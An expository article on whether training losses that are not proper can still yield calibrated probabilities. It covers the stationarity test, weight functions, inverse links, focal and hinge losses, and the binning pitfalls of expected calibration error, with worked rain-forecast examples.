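# Can a Non-Proper Training Loss Still Give Calibrated Probabilities?

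## Predicted probabilities, calibration and training losses

A probabilistic classifier answers a yes/no question, such as whether a patient has a disease, with a number between 0 and 1. People usually read this number as a probability. The classifier is calibrated if its numbers match the observed frequencies, so that the event happens in about eight of every ten cases where the model outputs 0.8.

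A model's predicted probabilities come from training, in which an algorithm adjusts the model to minimize a loss on past cases. The loss measures how badly the predictions fit the outcomes. A loss is called proper if it is smallest on average when the model outputs the true probability. Many losses in use are not proper and are smallest on average at some other output. The question is whether a model trained with one of these can still give calibrated probabilities.

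Suppose a model reads the pressure, humidity and wind each evening (its features) and produces a number q, called the raw output, for rain the next day. The true conditional probability, η, is the fraction of evenings with exactly the same readings that are followed by rain. η depends on which features the model uses. Adding a satellite image would put the same evening in a different group, with a different η.

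In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), the statistician Dawid doubted that anyone could pick out a set of days alike in all relevant respects, and preferred to do without a "true" probability of rain. His doubt is reasonable for a human forecaster, who draws on information that nobody could list, but it is much weaker for a model with a fixed list of inputs. For such a model, η is well defined, although nobody observes it. The loss has to use the observed outcome, rain or no rain, instead.

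### The loss and its minimiser

A loss for yes/no events consists of two functions of q, which Reid and Williamson (2009), in *Composite Binary Losses*, call partial losses: ℓ1(q) applies when the event happens and ℓ0(q) when it does not. For the squared loss, also called the Brier loss, they are

ℓ1(q) = (1−q)² and ℓ0(q) = q².

With squared loss, an output of 0.8 has a loss of 0.04 if it rains and 0.64 if it stays dry. The other common choice is log loss, also called cross-entropy, which has ℓ1(q) = −ln q and ℓ0(q) = −ln(1−q).

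On any single day, the squared loss is smallest at q = 1 if it rains and at q = 0 if it doesn't. It is smallest at the true probability only when averaged over days that look alike. Suppose the records contain 100 evenings with identical readings, and rain followed 80 of them. The model gets the same input on all 100 evenings, so it outputs the same q each time, and the total loss is 80(1−q)² + 20q².

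| Output q | Loss from the 80 rainy days | Loss from the 20 dry days | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20.0 | 5.0 | 25.0 |
| 0.7 | 7.2 | 9.8 | 17.0 |
| 0.8 | 3.2 | 12.8 | 16.0 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 16.2 | 17.0 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 20.0 | 20.0 |

Multiplying out the squares gives a total of 100(q − 0.8)² + 16. The first term is zero only at q = 0.8, so the total is smallest there. The 16 remains whatever the model outputs, because the readings do not determine whether it will rain.

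Dividing by the number of days gives the expected loss, the average loss of answering q when the true probability is η:

η·ℓ1(q) + (1−η)·ℓ0(q).

The minimiser is the q that makes the expected loss smallest for a given η. For the squared loss, the expected loss simplifies to (q−η)² + η(1−η), so the minimiser is always η. Log loss has the same minimiser.

This was the point of the squared loss from the beginning. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, was writing for the US Weather Bureau, where a forecaster could do better under some scoring systems by forecasting something other than what he expected. Brier wanted a score that gave no such incentive. In his example it rained on three days out of ten, and the best forecast for someone with no ability to tell the days apart was 0.3 every time. That forecast scored 0.42, against 0.44 for a constant 0.2.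 (Brier added up the errors for "rain" and "no rain", so his scores are twice the modern ones.)

The absolute loss behaves differently. It is the distance between q and the outcome, so ℓ1(q) = 1−q and ℓ0(q) = q. On the same 100 days the total is 80(1−q) + 20q = 80 − 60q, which is 32 at the true probability of 0.8 and keeps falling to 20 at q = 1. The teaching note *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026) gives the general result that the absolute loss is minimised at 1 whenever η is above one half and at 0 whenever η is below. A model that minimised this loss perfectly would therefore give rain a probability of 1 on these days, although one in five stays dry.

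A loss is proper if q = η is a minimiser for every η between 0 and 1, and strictly proper if it is the only minimiser for every such η. The absolute loss is not proper, although q = η is a minimiser at η = 0, η = 1 and η = 1/2 (where all outputs do equally well). The loss that counts wrong guesses, equal to 1 when q is on the wrong side of one half and 0 otherwise, is proper but not strictly proper. When η = 0.8, an output of 0.8 is a minimiser, but so is 0.51, so training on this loss gives no reason to prefer one to the other. For differentiable losses, propriety depends on a single condition on the slopes of ℓ1 and ℓ0.

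The definition concerns one group of identical days, while a model handles many groups at once. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, give a theorem that covers many groups. A loss is strictly proper exactly when, for any population of cases, the average loss is smallest if and only if the model outputs η on (almost) every case. The idea is that a model free to give any output for any readings can minimise the expected loss in each group separately, which also minimises the total.

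### Calibration is weaker than being right

A model is calibrated if, for every output q that it uses, the event happens in a fraction q of the cases that receive that output. A single output therefore cannot be calibrated or miscalibrated. *Classifier Calibration* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) reproduces a passage in which the UK Met Office explained its rain forecasts to the public this way. If the forecast is 80% and your garden stays dry, the forecast was not wrong, but over many days with that forecast, you should expect rain on about 80% of them.

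The definition of calibration groups days by the model's output, whereas η groups them by their readings. A model that outputs η everywhere is calibrated, but a calibrated model need not output η. The standard counterexample is a model that ignores its features and always outputs the base rate.

Suppose that out of 1,000 days, 250 have wet-looking readings with η = 0.8, and the other 750 have η = 0.2. Rain then falls on 200 + 150 = 350 days, a base rate of 0.35. Here are three models for this climate:

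| Model | Output on the 250 wet-looking days | Output on the other 750 | Calibrated? | Average squared loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True probabilities | 0.80 | 0.20 | Yes | 0.1600 |
| Base rate | 0.35 | 0.35 | Yes | 0.2275 |
| Slightly timid | 0.75 | 0.25 | No | 0.1625 |

The base-rate model outputs 0.35 every day and it rains on 35% of those days, so it is perfectly calibrated, but it is useless for deciding which days to take an umbrella. Dawid made the same point about a forecaster who always quotes the long-run frequency of rain, and Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, make it with a classifier that outputs 0.5 for every picture in a set that is half dogs and half cats.

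The timid model, by contrast, is miscalibrated at both of its outputs, but its predictions are much closer to the truth than the base rate is, and its squared loss is far lower. So calibration is not sufficient for a good model or strictly necessary for a useful one.

When probabilities are calibrated, people can use them directly to make decisions with unequal costs. Silva Filho and colleagues give a rule for such decisions. If a false alarm costs four times as much as a miss, one should act only when the probability exceeds 4/(4+1) = 0.8. If the costs change, they can move the threshold accordingly. If the outputs are miscalibrated, 0.8 is the wrong threshold, and finding the right one takes fresh data.

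### Reliability diagrams and the expected calibration error

To check calibration, one collects cases with known outcomes, bins them by the model's output, and compares the average output in each bin with the observed frequency of the event. A reliability diagram plots the average output on the horizontal axis and the observed frequency on the vertical axis. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. Points above the diagonal mean the event happens more often than predicted.

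The method is old, and Silva Filho and colleagues redraw an early example, a table of 123 rain forecasts from 1920. Rain followed 8 of the 15 forecasts between 40% and 49%, or 53%. Most of the forecasts were a little too low. Two other patterns are common in machine learning. An underconfident model has outputs too close to one half, so its points lie below the diagonal on the left and above it on the right. An overconfident model has outputs too close to 0 and 1, and its points show the reverse pattern.

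The expected calibration error, or ECE, condenses the diagram into one number: the average gap between output and frequency, with each bin weighted by its share of the cases. (Silva Filho and colleagues prefer "estimated" to "expected", since in practice one computes it from a sample.) Take a new rain model, tested on 1,000 days with three bins:

| Bin | Days | Average output | Rainy days | Observed frequency | Gap |
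|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1/3 | 500 | 0.10 | 75 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| 1/3 to 2/3 | 300 | 0.50 | 150 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 2/3 to 1 | 200 | 0.90 | 160 | 0.80 | 0.10 |

The ECE is 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.045. The model is somewhat overconfident at both ends and looks perfectly calibrated in the middle.

The middle bin may not be perfect, though. Suppose its 300 days consist of 150 with output 0.4 and 150 with output 0.6, and that rain followed on 75 days in each half. The model's output is then 0.1 too low on the first half and 0.1 too high on the second, and the errors cancel in the bin's average. Splitting the bin into these two halves raises the ECE from 0.045 to 0.075, even though the predictions and outcomes are the same.

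Kumar and colleagues prove that, leaving sampling noise aside, this kind of cancellation can make the binned error smaller than the true calibration error but never larger. For any set of bins, they construct a case in which the binned error is zero and the true error is at least 0.49. They also tested an image classifier on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. With the usual 15 bins, the measured error was about 0.02, but finer bins showed that the true error was at least twice that.

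With too many bins, noise dominates the measured calibration error. If each bin holds one day and a perfectly calibrated model predicts 0.8, the observed frequency in that bin is either 1 or 0. The gap is then 0.2 with probability 0.8 and 0.8 with probability 0.2, which averages 0.32, so the model would appear badly calibrated.

The effect of the number of bins on ECE varies from case to case. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) reports that the ECE of the language model GPT-5.2 on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, differed by up to about 13% in relative terms between 10 and 20 bins, because the model's stated confidence clusters on a few values such as 95 and 100. *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction in Multimodal Clinical Condition* (2026) recomputed the ECE of medical classifiers with 5, 15, 20 and 50 bins. The overall ECE changed moderately, but the main finding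 held for every bin count: calibration was much worse for patients who had the condition than for those who did not.

No estimator removes the difficulty entirely. Chatterjee and Barber (2026), in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, restate a result for squared ECE, which averages the squared gaps. If a model's outputs fill even a small interval around one half, then any estimator will be off by about 0.125 or more on average for some populations, however many cases are collected. Their own measure avoids bins by sorting the cases by output and multiplying each case's error by its neighbour's. On average, it never exceeds the true squared ECE, and it comes close when the miscalibration varies smoothly with the output, which seems a fair assumption for most models.

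An ECE of 0.02 depends on the sample and the bins as well as the model. A model that always predicts the base rate has an ECE of zero, so Silva Filho and colleagues recommend reporting a proper loss alongside ECE.

### Which predictions are supposed to be calibrated?

The answer to "Does this loss give calibrated probabilities?" can differ between the ideal minimiser, the model as trained, and the model after its output has been corrected.

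The ideal minimiser is the model that outputs the q with the lowest expected loss for every combination of features. With unlimited data and no restriction on the model, training would reach it. Whether it is calibrated depends only on the loss and on which values of η occur. For a strictly proper loss, the ideal minimiser is η, so it is calibrated. For the absolute loss, in the climate of 250 wet-looking days and 750 others, it outputs 1 on the wet-looking days and 0 on the others. Rain follows 80% of the days with output 1 and 20% of the days with output 0, so it is not calibrated, and its ECE is 0.2.

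A trained model is a particular network or regression, fitted to a finite sample by an algorithm that stops at some point, so it may not be near the ideal minimiser. Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) stress in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* that this matters for proper losses too, since a restricted family of models may not contain the true conditional probability η, and the best model in the family can be badly miscalibrated. Knowing whether a loss is proper is therefore not enough to establish whether a given model is calibrated, which has to be checked on test data.

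The corrected model applies a function, usually fitted on data held out from training, to each raw output of the trained model. For the absolute-loss model, this function replaces 1 with 0.8 and 0 with 0.2. The result is calibrated, and here it also recovers η exactly, partly because this climate has only two kinds of day. If some wet-looking days had η = 0.9 and the rest had η = 0.7, the absolute-loss model would output 1 for both, and no function of that output could separate them.

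## The stationarity test for a proper loss

Proving from the definition that a loss is proper requires minimising the expected loss for every η between 0 and 1. If the partial losses are differentiable, one can instead take two derivatives and do a line of algebra.

For a fixed η, the expected loss is a curve in q, with slope

η·ℓ1′(q) + (1−η)·ℓ0′(q).

If the loss is proper, the curve has a minimum at q = η. A smooth curve is flat at a minimum inside the interval, so the slope there must be zero, and this must hold whatever η is. Writing p for the common value of q and η gives the stationarity test:

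p·ℓ1′(p) + (1−p)·ℓ0′(p) = 0 for every p between 0 and 1.

The endpoints 0 and 1 are left out because a curve can have its minimum at an edge without being flat there.

Raising the output slightly reduces the loss when the event happens and increases it when it doesn't. The equation requires these two effects to balance on average. When η = 0.8, the event happens four times as often as not, so ℓ0 must rise four times as fast as ℓ1 falls. The squared loss meets this condition, with slopes ℓ1′ = −0.4 and ℓ0′ = 1.6 at p = 0.8. In general, the ratio −ℓ0′/ℓ1′ must equal the odds, p/(1−p).

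The condition comes from educational testing. Shuford, Albert and Massengill (1966), in *Admissible Probability Measurement Procedures*, wanted students to give a probability for each possible answer instead of picking one. They looked for scoring systems under which a student maximises the expected score only by reporting honest probabilities. For questions with two possible answers, they derived the necessary and sufficient condition and a method for generating any number of such systems. Savage (1971) characterised the same scoring systems by the shape of a curve. Reid and Williamson state both results for machine learning losses.

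### Three losses put to the test

For log loss, ℓ1′(p) = −1/p and ℓ0′(p) = 1/(1−p), so the left-hand side is −1 + 1 = 0 at every p. For squared loss, ℓ1′(p) = −2(1−p) and ℓ0′(p) = 2p, so the two terms are −2p(1−p) and 2p(1−p), which cancel.

The absolute loss has slopes −1 and +1 everywhere, which gives

p·(−1) + (1−p)·1 = 1 − 2p.

This is zero only at p = 1/2, so the absolute loss fails the test. When the left-hand side is not zero, we call it the remainder.

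The squared and absolute losses both belong to the family |y−q|^r, where y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Buja, Stuetzle and Shen (2005) ran the test on the whole family in *Loss Functions for Binary Class Probability Estimation and Classification* and found that only r = 2, the squared loss, passes. The cubed error, for example, has the remainder 3p(1−p)(2p−1). Small changes to a proper loss usually make it non-proper, even if the new loss still looks like a sensible measure of distance.

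### Why zero slope is not enough

The negated squared loss, with ℓ1(q) = −(1−q)² and ℓ0(q) = −q², satisfies the stationarity equation at every p, because both slopes change sign and the two terms still cancel. But its expected loss is −(q−η)² − η(1−η), which is highest at q = η, so the true probability is the worst possible answer. When the event has probability 0.8, the minimiser is 0. The equation still holds because the slope is zero at a maximum as well as at a minimum.

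To rule this out, divide the equation by p(1−p) and rearrange:

−ℓ1′(p)/(1−p) = ℓ0′(p)/p = w(p).

The common value w(p) is called the weight function. Substituting ℓ1′(q) = −(1−q)·w(q) and ℓ0′(q) = q·w(q) into the slope of the expected loss, most terms cancel and leave

slope = (q − η)·w(q).

If w is never negative, the expected loss never rises as q increases to η and never falls after that, so η is a minimiser. The complete test is therefore the equation together with w ≥ 0, which is how Reid and Williamson state the theorem. The extra condition is easy to check because, once the equation holds, it is enough that ℓ0 never decreases as q rises.

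The weight is 2 for the squared loss, 1/(p(1−p)) for log loss, and −2 for the flipped squared loss. (Some tables list 1 for the squared loss because they halve it. Multiplying a loss by a positive constant changes the weight but not the minimiser.)

A proper loss is strictly proper exactly when there is no interval on which its weight w is zero throughout. For example, suppose w is zero between 0.4 and 0.6 and positive elsewhere. The expected loss is then constant between 0.4 and 0.6, so when η = 0.5, every output in that range minimizes it.

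### What the weight measures

All strictly proper losses have the same minimiser, η, so the weight matters only when the model can't reach η everywhere. Buja and colleagues show that, close to the truth, the expected loss exceeds its minimum by about ½·w(η)·(q−η)². For squared loss, w is constant, so an error of a given size adds the same amount to the expected loss at every η. For log loss, w is 4 at η = 0.5 and about 101 at η = 0.99, so the same tiny error adds roughly 25 times as much at 0.99 as at 0.5.

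Buja and colleagues think this emphasis on extreme probabilities can harm simple models such as logistic regression, and they propose choosing w to peak around the decision threshold. However, *Bregman Divergence Bounds and Universality Properties of the Logarithmic Loss* (Painsky and Wornell, 2018) proves that excess log loss bounds, up to a constant factor, the excess under every smooth and convex strictly proper loss that is zero for perfect predictions. A small excess squared loss does not guarantee a small excess log loss. If η = 0.01 and the model outputs 0, the excess squared loss is only 0.0001, while the excess log loss is infinite.

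The weight has a second meaning, in terms of decisions. Suppose someone acts whenever the output is at least t, and that a false alarm costs t and a miss costs 1−t, which makes t the right threshold under the cost rule given earlier. Now imagine one such person for every threshold t between 0 and 1, and add up their costs for a single output q, counting each person with weight w(t). If the event does not happen, everyone with a threshold below q has raised a false alarm. If it does happen, everyone with a threshold above q has missed it. The totals are

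ℓ0(q) = ∫₀^q t·w(t) dt and ℓ1(q) = ∫_q^1 (1−t)·w(t) dt.

When w = 2, these integrals are q² and (1−q)², which is the squared loss. Schervish showed in 1989 that essentially every proper loss for yes/no events is a weighted sum of this kind, so choosing a proper loss means choosing how much weight to give each threshold.

*Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (2026) uses this sum to evaluate a classifier whose output is hidden, when one can only ask whether the output is at least a chosen threshold t. The term for t depends on the output only through this yes/no answer, so such answers are enough for an unbiased estimate of the classifier's average squared loss or log loss.

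### Losses without derivatives

The simple form of the test uses the slope of the loss, so it cannot be applied where a loss jumps. Savage's characterisation covers losses with jumps too. For a fixed output q, the expected loss η·ℓ1(q) + (1−η)·ℓ0(q) is a straight line in η, running from ℓ0(q) at η = 0 to ℓ1(q) at η = 1. The lowest expected loss that any output can achieve at each η forms a curve, G(η), that lies on or below all these lines. This curve is always concave, meaning it never bends upwards. The loss is proper exactly when the line for each output q touches G at η = q.

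For the squared loss, G(η) = η(1−η). The line for the output 0.8 falls from 0.64 at η = 0 to 0.04 at η = 1, and it touches G at η = 0.8, where both equal 0.16. For the absolute loss, G rises linearly from 0 to 0.5 at η = 1/2, then falls linearly back to 0. The line for the output 0.8 falls from 0.8 at η = 0 to 0.2 at η = 1. At η = 0.8 the line is at 0.32 and G is at 0.2, so they do not touch there.

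For smooth losses, the weight w is the negative of G's second derivative, so the two characterisations agree. Waghmare and Ziegel give the general version, in which G may have corners and a supporting line replaces the tangent.

The 0–1 loss, which counts wrong guesses, has the same tent-shaped curve G, with its corner at 1/2. Every output above 1/2 has the line 1−η, which lies along the whole right side of the tent, and every output below 1/2 has the line η, which lies along the left side. Each line touches G where it should, so the loss is proper. It isn't strictly proper, because different outputs, such as 0.51 and 0.8, share a line. The weight w is a point mass at 1/2 and zero everywhere else.

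A loss with jumps can satisfy the derivative test almost everywhere without being proper. Take a version of the 0–1 loss in which a wrong "yes" (an output above 1/2 when the event does not happen) gives a loss of 4 and a wrong "no" gives a loss of 1. The slopes for both outcomes are zero except at 1/2, so the equation becomes 0 = 0 almost everywhere. When η = 0.7, an output above 1/2 has an expected loss of 0.3 × 4 = 1.2, while an output below 1/2 has an expected loss of 0.7. The loss is therefore not proper, because reporting the true probability does not minimise the expected loss.

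The remedy is to apply the equation to jumps as well, replacing the slopes of ℓ1 and ℓ0 with their changes at the jump point t. The ordinary 0–1 loss passes, since ½·(−1) + ½·(+1) = 0. The 4-to-1 version fails, since ½·(−1) + ½·(+4) = 1.5. Moving its jump from 1/2 to 0.8 makes the loss pass, since 0.8·(−1) + 0.2·(+4) = 0. If the partial losses are continuous and have only a few corners, it is enough to run the test at all the other points.

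*A simple integral representation of single-event scoring rules* (Pruss, 2026) gives a formula that requires neither derivatives nor continuity. Translated from rewards to losses, it shows that any ℓ1 that never increases with q has a partner ℓ0 that makes the pair proper, and that this partner is unique up to a constant (apart from its value at q = 1). A loss with such an ℓ1 that fails the test can therefore be made proper by replacing only ℓ0. If ℓ1(q) = 1−q, as in the absolute loss, the proper partner is ℓ0(q) = −q − ln(1−q) instead of q. The two are almost equal at q = 0.8 (0.81 against 0.80), but at 0.99 the proper partner is 3.6 and the absolute loss only 0.99. The test depends on the slope of ℓ0, however, which must be q/(1−q). At q = 0.8 the required slope is 4, while the absolute loss has a slope of 1.

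### The sign of the remainder

The remainder at p is the slope of the expected loss with respect to the output, evaluated at output p when the true probability is p. If it is positive, lowering the output slightly below p reduces the expected loss, so the minimiser lies below p. If it is negative, the minimiser lies above p.

Focal loss, a modification of log loss that is popular in image recognition, has ℓ1(q) = −(1−q)²·ln q and ℓ0(q) = −q²·ln(1−q) in its common version with the parameter γ = 2. At p = 0.8 the slopes are about −0.139 and 5.775, so the remainder is

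0.8 × (−0.139) + 0.2 × 5.775 ≈ +1.04.

ℓ0 rises about 41 times as fast as ℓ1 falls, when a factor of 4 would balance. A model that minimises focal loss will therefore answer less than 0.8 when the true probability is 0.8.

| Loss | Remainder at p = 0.2 | Remainder at p = 0.8 | Minimiser when η = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss, squared loss | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Absolute loss | +0.60 | −0.60 | above 0.8 |
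| Cubed error | −0.29 | +0.29 | below 0.8 |
| Focal loss, γ = 2 | −1.04 | +1.04 | below 0.8 |

The absolute loss moves predictions away from 1/2, which makes them overconfident, while the cubed error and focal loss move them towards 1/2.

The size of the remainder doesn't measure how far the minimiser is from η. Multiplying the cubed error by ten raises its remainder at η = 0.8 from 0.29 to 2.9, but the minimiser stays at 2/3. Finding the distance requires the inverse link, the function that maps the minimiser back to η.

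The sign rule also assumes that the expected loss has a single valley, meaning that it falls to its minimum and then rises. With two valleys, the slope at η shows which way is downhill, but the lowest point may be in the other direction. Every proper loss has a single valley, since its slope is (q−η)·w(q). A loss that fails the test also has a single valley if ℓ1 and ℓ0 are both convex, as they are for every loss in the table.

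### Passing at a single point

The absolute loss passes the test only at 1/2, but its minimiser is on the correct side of 1/2 for every η. Reid and Williamson prove the general rule. If, at some point c, the remainder is zero, ℓ1 is falling and ℓ0 is rising, then the minimiser is on the same side of c as η for every η ≠ c. Thresholding the raw output at c therefore gives the right decision for that threshold, even if its other values are wrong.

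At a fixed output q = c, the slope of the expected loss is η·ℓ1′(c) + (1−η)·ℓ0′(c). This slope is zero when η = c, and it decreases as η grows because ℓ1′(c) is negative and ℓ0′(c) is positive. So the slope at c is negative when η > c, which puts the minimum above c, and positive when η < c, which puts the minimum below c.

Any differentiable loss that treats the two outcomes symmetrically, so that ℓ0(q) = ℓ1(1−q), has a zero remainder at 1/2, which is how a loss can be good for classification but bad for estimating probabilities. *On Focal Loss for Class-Posterior Probability Estimation* (Charoenphakdee, Vongkulbhisal and colleagues, 2020) proves that minimising focal loss leads to the best possible classifier, but that the loss is not strictly proper for any γ > 0. Losses with the first property are called "classification-calibrated", an unfortunate name because they don't necessarily produce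 calibrated probabilities.

A model that gives correct decisions at a threshold of 1/2 can still give wrong ones at other thresholds. In the earlier case where a false alarm costs 4 and a miss costs 1, one should act only when η is above 0.8. If η = 0.7, the absolute-loss model outputs 1, so cutting at 0.8 leads to acting, at an expected cost of 1.2 instead of 0.7. Changing the loss to ℓ0(q) = 4q, with ℓ1(q) = 1−q as before, makes the remainder 4 − 5p, which is zero at 0.8. Cutting at 0.8 then gives the correct decision, but cutting at 1/2 no longer gives the likelier outcome.

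Reid and Williamson show that a loss gives the right decision at every threshold if and only if it is strictly proper. If a loss is proper but not strictly proper, its decisions are right at thresholds c where the weight w(c) is not zero.

The proof of their rule for a single point uses only the slope at c, so the rule also needs the single-valley assumption, which the theorem omits. The loss ℓ1(q) = q(1−q)² and its mirror image ℓ0(q) = q²(1−q) satisfy the conditions at 1/2, where their slopes are −1/4 and +1/4 and the remainder is zero. But both are zero at q = 0 and q = 1, so a model that always predicts 0 has zero loss, even if the event is almost certain to happen.

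## How a failed test moves the minimiser

The sign of the remainder gives the direction in which a non-proper loss moves the minimiser. To find how far it moves, set the slope of the expected loss to zero again, but solve for η instead of q. At any minimiser q strictly between 0 and 1,

η·ℓ1′(q) + (1−η)·ℓ0′(q) = 0,

and collecting the terms in η gives η = λ(q), with

λ(q) = ℓ0′(q) / (ℓ0′(q) − ℓ1′(q)).

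This function is the inverse link, which Reid and Williamson derive as a corollary of the stationarity test. It maps an output to the true probability whose minimiser is that output. If ℓ1 falls and ℓ0 rises as q increases, its value lies between 0 and 1.

The cubed error has slopes −3(1−q)² for label 1 and 3q² for label 0, so λ(q) = q²/(q² + (1−q)²). The function λ squares the odds of the output, so an output of 2/3, with odds of 2 to 1, corresponds to odds of 4 to 1, or a true probability of 0.8.

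| Output q of the cubed-error minimiser | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True probability λ(q) | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.99 |

If the ideal cubed-error model outputs 0.8, then, the event happens in 94% of such cases.

A loss passes the stationarity test exactly when λ(q) = q at every output. For any other loss, the remainder at p splits into two factors:

remainder = (ℓ0′(p) − ℓ1′(p)) · (λ(p) − p).

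The first factor is the combined steepness of the partial losses, and the second is the distortion. For the cubed error at 0.8, the product is 2.04 × 0.14 ≈ 0.29. Multiplying a loss by a constant changes the steepness but not λ.

### Outputs that are not between 0 and 1

Nothing in the derivation requires q to look like a probability. Many classifiers output a score v, which can be any real number, with large positive scores for a confident yes. The formula for λ applies to scores too. Mey and Loog (2019), in *Consistency and Finite Sample Behavior of Binary Class Probability Estimation*, list the inverse links of the common losses on this scale:

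| Loss | If the event happens | If it does not | Inverse link λ(v) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared | (1−v)² | (1+v)² | (v+1)/2 |
| Logistic | ln(1+e^(−v)) | ln(1+e^v) | 1/(1+e^(−v)) |
| Squared hinge | max(0, 1−v)² | max(0, 1+v)² | (v+1)/2, cut off at 0 and 1 |
| Hinge | max(0, 1−v) | max(0, 1+v) | none |

The inverse link of the logistic loss is the sigmoid function, which most neural networks for yes/no questions use as their last step. It converts a score of 1.39, which is not a probability, into a probability of 0.8. The raw outputs of a model trained with a non-proper loss on the scale from 0 to 1 need a similar conversion, but people are tempted to read them directly because they look like probabilities.

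### Why the order survives

Suppose ℓ1 falls and ℓ0 rises over the whole range of outputs. A larger η then never gets a smaller minimiser. To prove this, let b be a minimiser when the true probability is η, and let a be any output below b. Moving from a to b changes the expected loss by

η·[ℓ1(b) − ℓ1(a)] + (1−η)·[ℓ0(b) − ℓ0(a)].

The first bracket is negative and the second is positive. Since b is a minimiser at η, the change there is zero or negative. Any larger η puts more weight on the negative bracket and less on the positive one, so the change becomes strictly negative and a is worse than b. This holds for every a below b, so the new minimiser is at b or above it.

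The proof uses no derivatives and does not assume that the expected loss has a single valley. It does need the partial losses to run in the assumed directions. The negated squared loss, whose partial losses run in the opposite directions, is minimised at 0 when η = 0.8 and at 1 when η = 0.2, so the order is reversed. The proof also needs at least one partial loss to change between a and b. Under the 0–1 loss, 0.8 is a minimiser when η = 0.6 and 0.51 is a minimiser when η = 0.9, because the loss is the same for all outputs on the same side of one half.

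A loss that meets the conditions can move probabilities further apart, bring them closer together or make them equal, but it cannot reverse their order. Sorting cases by the ideal model's output therefore sorts them by η, apart from ties. Decisions also stay the same if the threshold is adjusted to match the outputs. For example, acting when η is above 0.8 is equivalent to acting when the cubed-error minimiser's output is above 2/3.

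### When two probabilities share an output

Stretching and squeezing can be undone with λ, but merging cannot, so it matters when merging occurs. Suppose two different true probabilities, η and η*, share a minimiser q strictly inside the range, and both partial losses are differentiable there. The slope of the expected loss is then zero for both:

η·ℓ1′(q) + (1−η)·ℓ0′(q) = 0 and η*·ℓ1′(q) + (1−η*)·ℓ0′(q) = 0.

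Subtracting one equation from the other gives (η − η*)·(ℓ1′(q) − ℓ0′(q)) = 0. Since η ≠ η*, the two slopes are equal, and substituting equal slopes into either equation shows that both are zero. Two different probabilities can therefore share the minimiser q only if q is an endpoint of the range, a kink where a derivative does not exist, or a flat spot where both slopes are zero.

Different true probabilities most often get the same output at the endpoints 0 and 1. For example, adding the absolute loss to the squared loss gives ℓ1(q) = (1−q)² + (1−q) and ℓ0(q) = q² + q. The inverse link is then λ(q) = (2q+1)/4, which ranges from 1/4 to 3/4. For η between these values the minimiser is 2η − 1/2, so a true probability of 0.6 becomes 0.7. For η above 3/4 the expected loss is still falling when q reaches 1, so 0.76 and 0.99 both get the output 1. In general, every η at or above λ(1) gets the output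 1, and every η at or below λ(0) gets the output 0.

The squared loss and the cubed error avoid this because ℓ1 flattens out as q approaches 1, which makes λ(1) = 1. Log loss avoids it because ℓ0 becomes infinitely steep, even though ℓ1 still has a slope of −1. The absolute loss has λ(q) = 1/2 everywhere, so it merges all the probabilities on each side of one half.

The hinge loss shows how a kink can give different probabilities the same minimiser. When the event happens, the loss falls with slope −1 until the score v reaches 1, and is zero after that. For a true probability η, the expected loss has slope 1 − 2η just below v = 1 and 1 − η just above it. If η is between 1/2 and 1, the slope changes from negative to positive at that point, so the minimiser is 1 whether η is 0.51 or 0.99. The inverse link λ jumps from 1/2 to 1 at the kink, and all the probabilities it skips share that minimiser.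 A kink that changes the slopes of the loss for both outcomes by the same factor does not have this effect, because λ depends only on the ratio of the two slopes.

The support vector machine, which uses the hinge loss, has the advantage that its fitted form often depends on only some of the training cases, because cases beyond the kink do not affect the fit. In *Sparseness vs Estimating Conditional Probabilities*, Bartlett and Tewari (2007) prove that this sparseness does not occur when the loss allows unambiguous estimates of the conditional probability, and they work out the exact trade-off between the two for a family of convex losses.

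The 0–1 loss merges through flat spots, since any output above one half is a minimiser for every η above one half.

It is harmless for one η to have many minimisers. Under the squared hinge loss, every score from 1 upwards is a minimiser when η = 1, and λ maps all of them back to 1. Mey and Loog's general condition, which needs no derivatives, allows for this. One can recover η from the minimiser if there is a link, a function from probabilities to outputs, that picks a minimiser for every η and never picks one that is also a minimiser for another η. They first had to exclude links that send every probability to the same output, because all predictions then have the same loss and η is a minimiser by default.

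### Jumps

The inverse link also shows where the expected loss rises and falls, since its slope at the output q equals

(ℓ0′(q) − ℓ1′(q)) · (λ(q) − η).

The expected loss falls where λ(q) is below η and rises where it is above. If λ increases throughout, it crosses η at most once, so the expected loss has a single local minimum. If λ decreases somewhere, it can cross η several times, and the expected loss can have several local minima.

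A loss that behaves like this is easy to build, because partial losses with slopes ℓ0′ = λ and ℓ1′ = λ − 1 have λ as their inverse link. Suppose λ rises linearly from 0 to 0.6 as q goes from 0 to 0.4, falls linearly to 0.4 at q = 0.6, and rises linearly to 1 at q = 1. When η = 0.5, the expected loss has two equally low minima, at q = 1/3 and q = 2/3, with a local maximum between them. The left minimum is lower when η is slightly below 0.5, and the right one is lower when η is slightly above it.

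| True probability η | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimiser | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.70 |

The minimiser never takes a value between 1/3 and 2/3, so the raw outputs make η = 0.49 and η = 0.51 look like very different probabilities. However, λ still recovers η from the output. For example, λ(0.30) = 0.45 and λ(0.70) = 0.55. Training by small steps can also stop in the shallower valley, which is at 0.63 when η = 0.45. The outputs then no longer follow the order of η, but λ(0.63) is still 0.45 because the zero-slope equation holds at the bottom of every valley.

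If both partial losses are convex, the minimiser cannot jump. The odds of λ(q) are ℓ0′(q) divided by −ℓ1′(q), and convexity means that the numerator never falls and the denominator never rises, so λ cannot fall.

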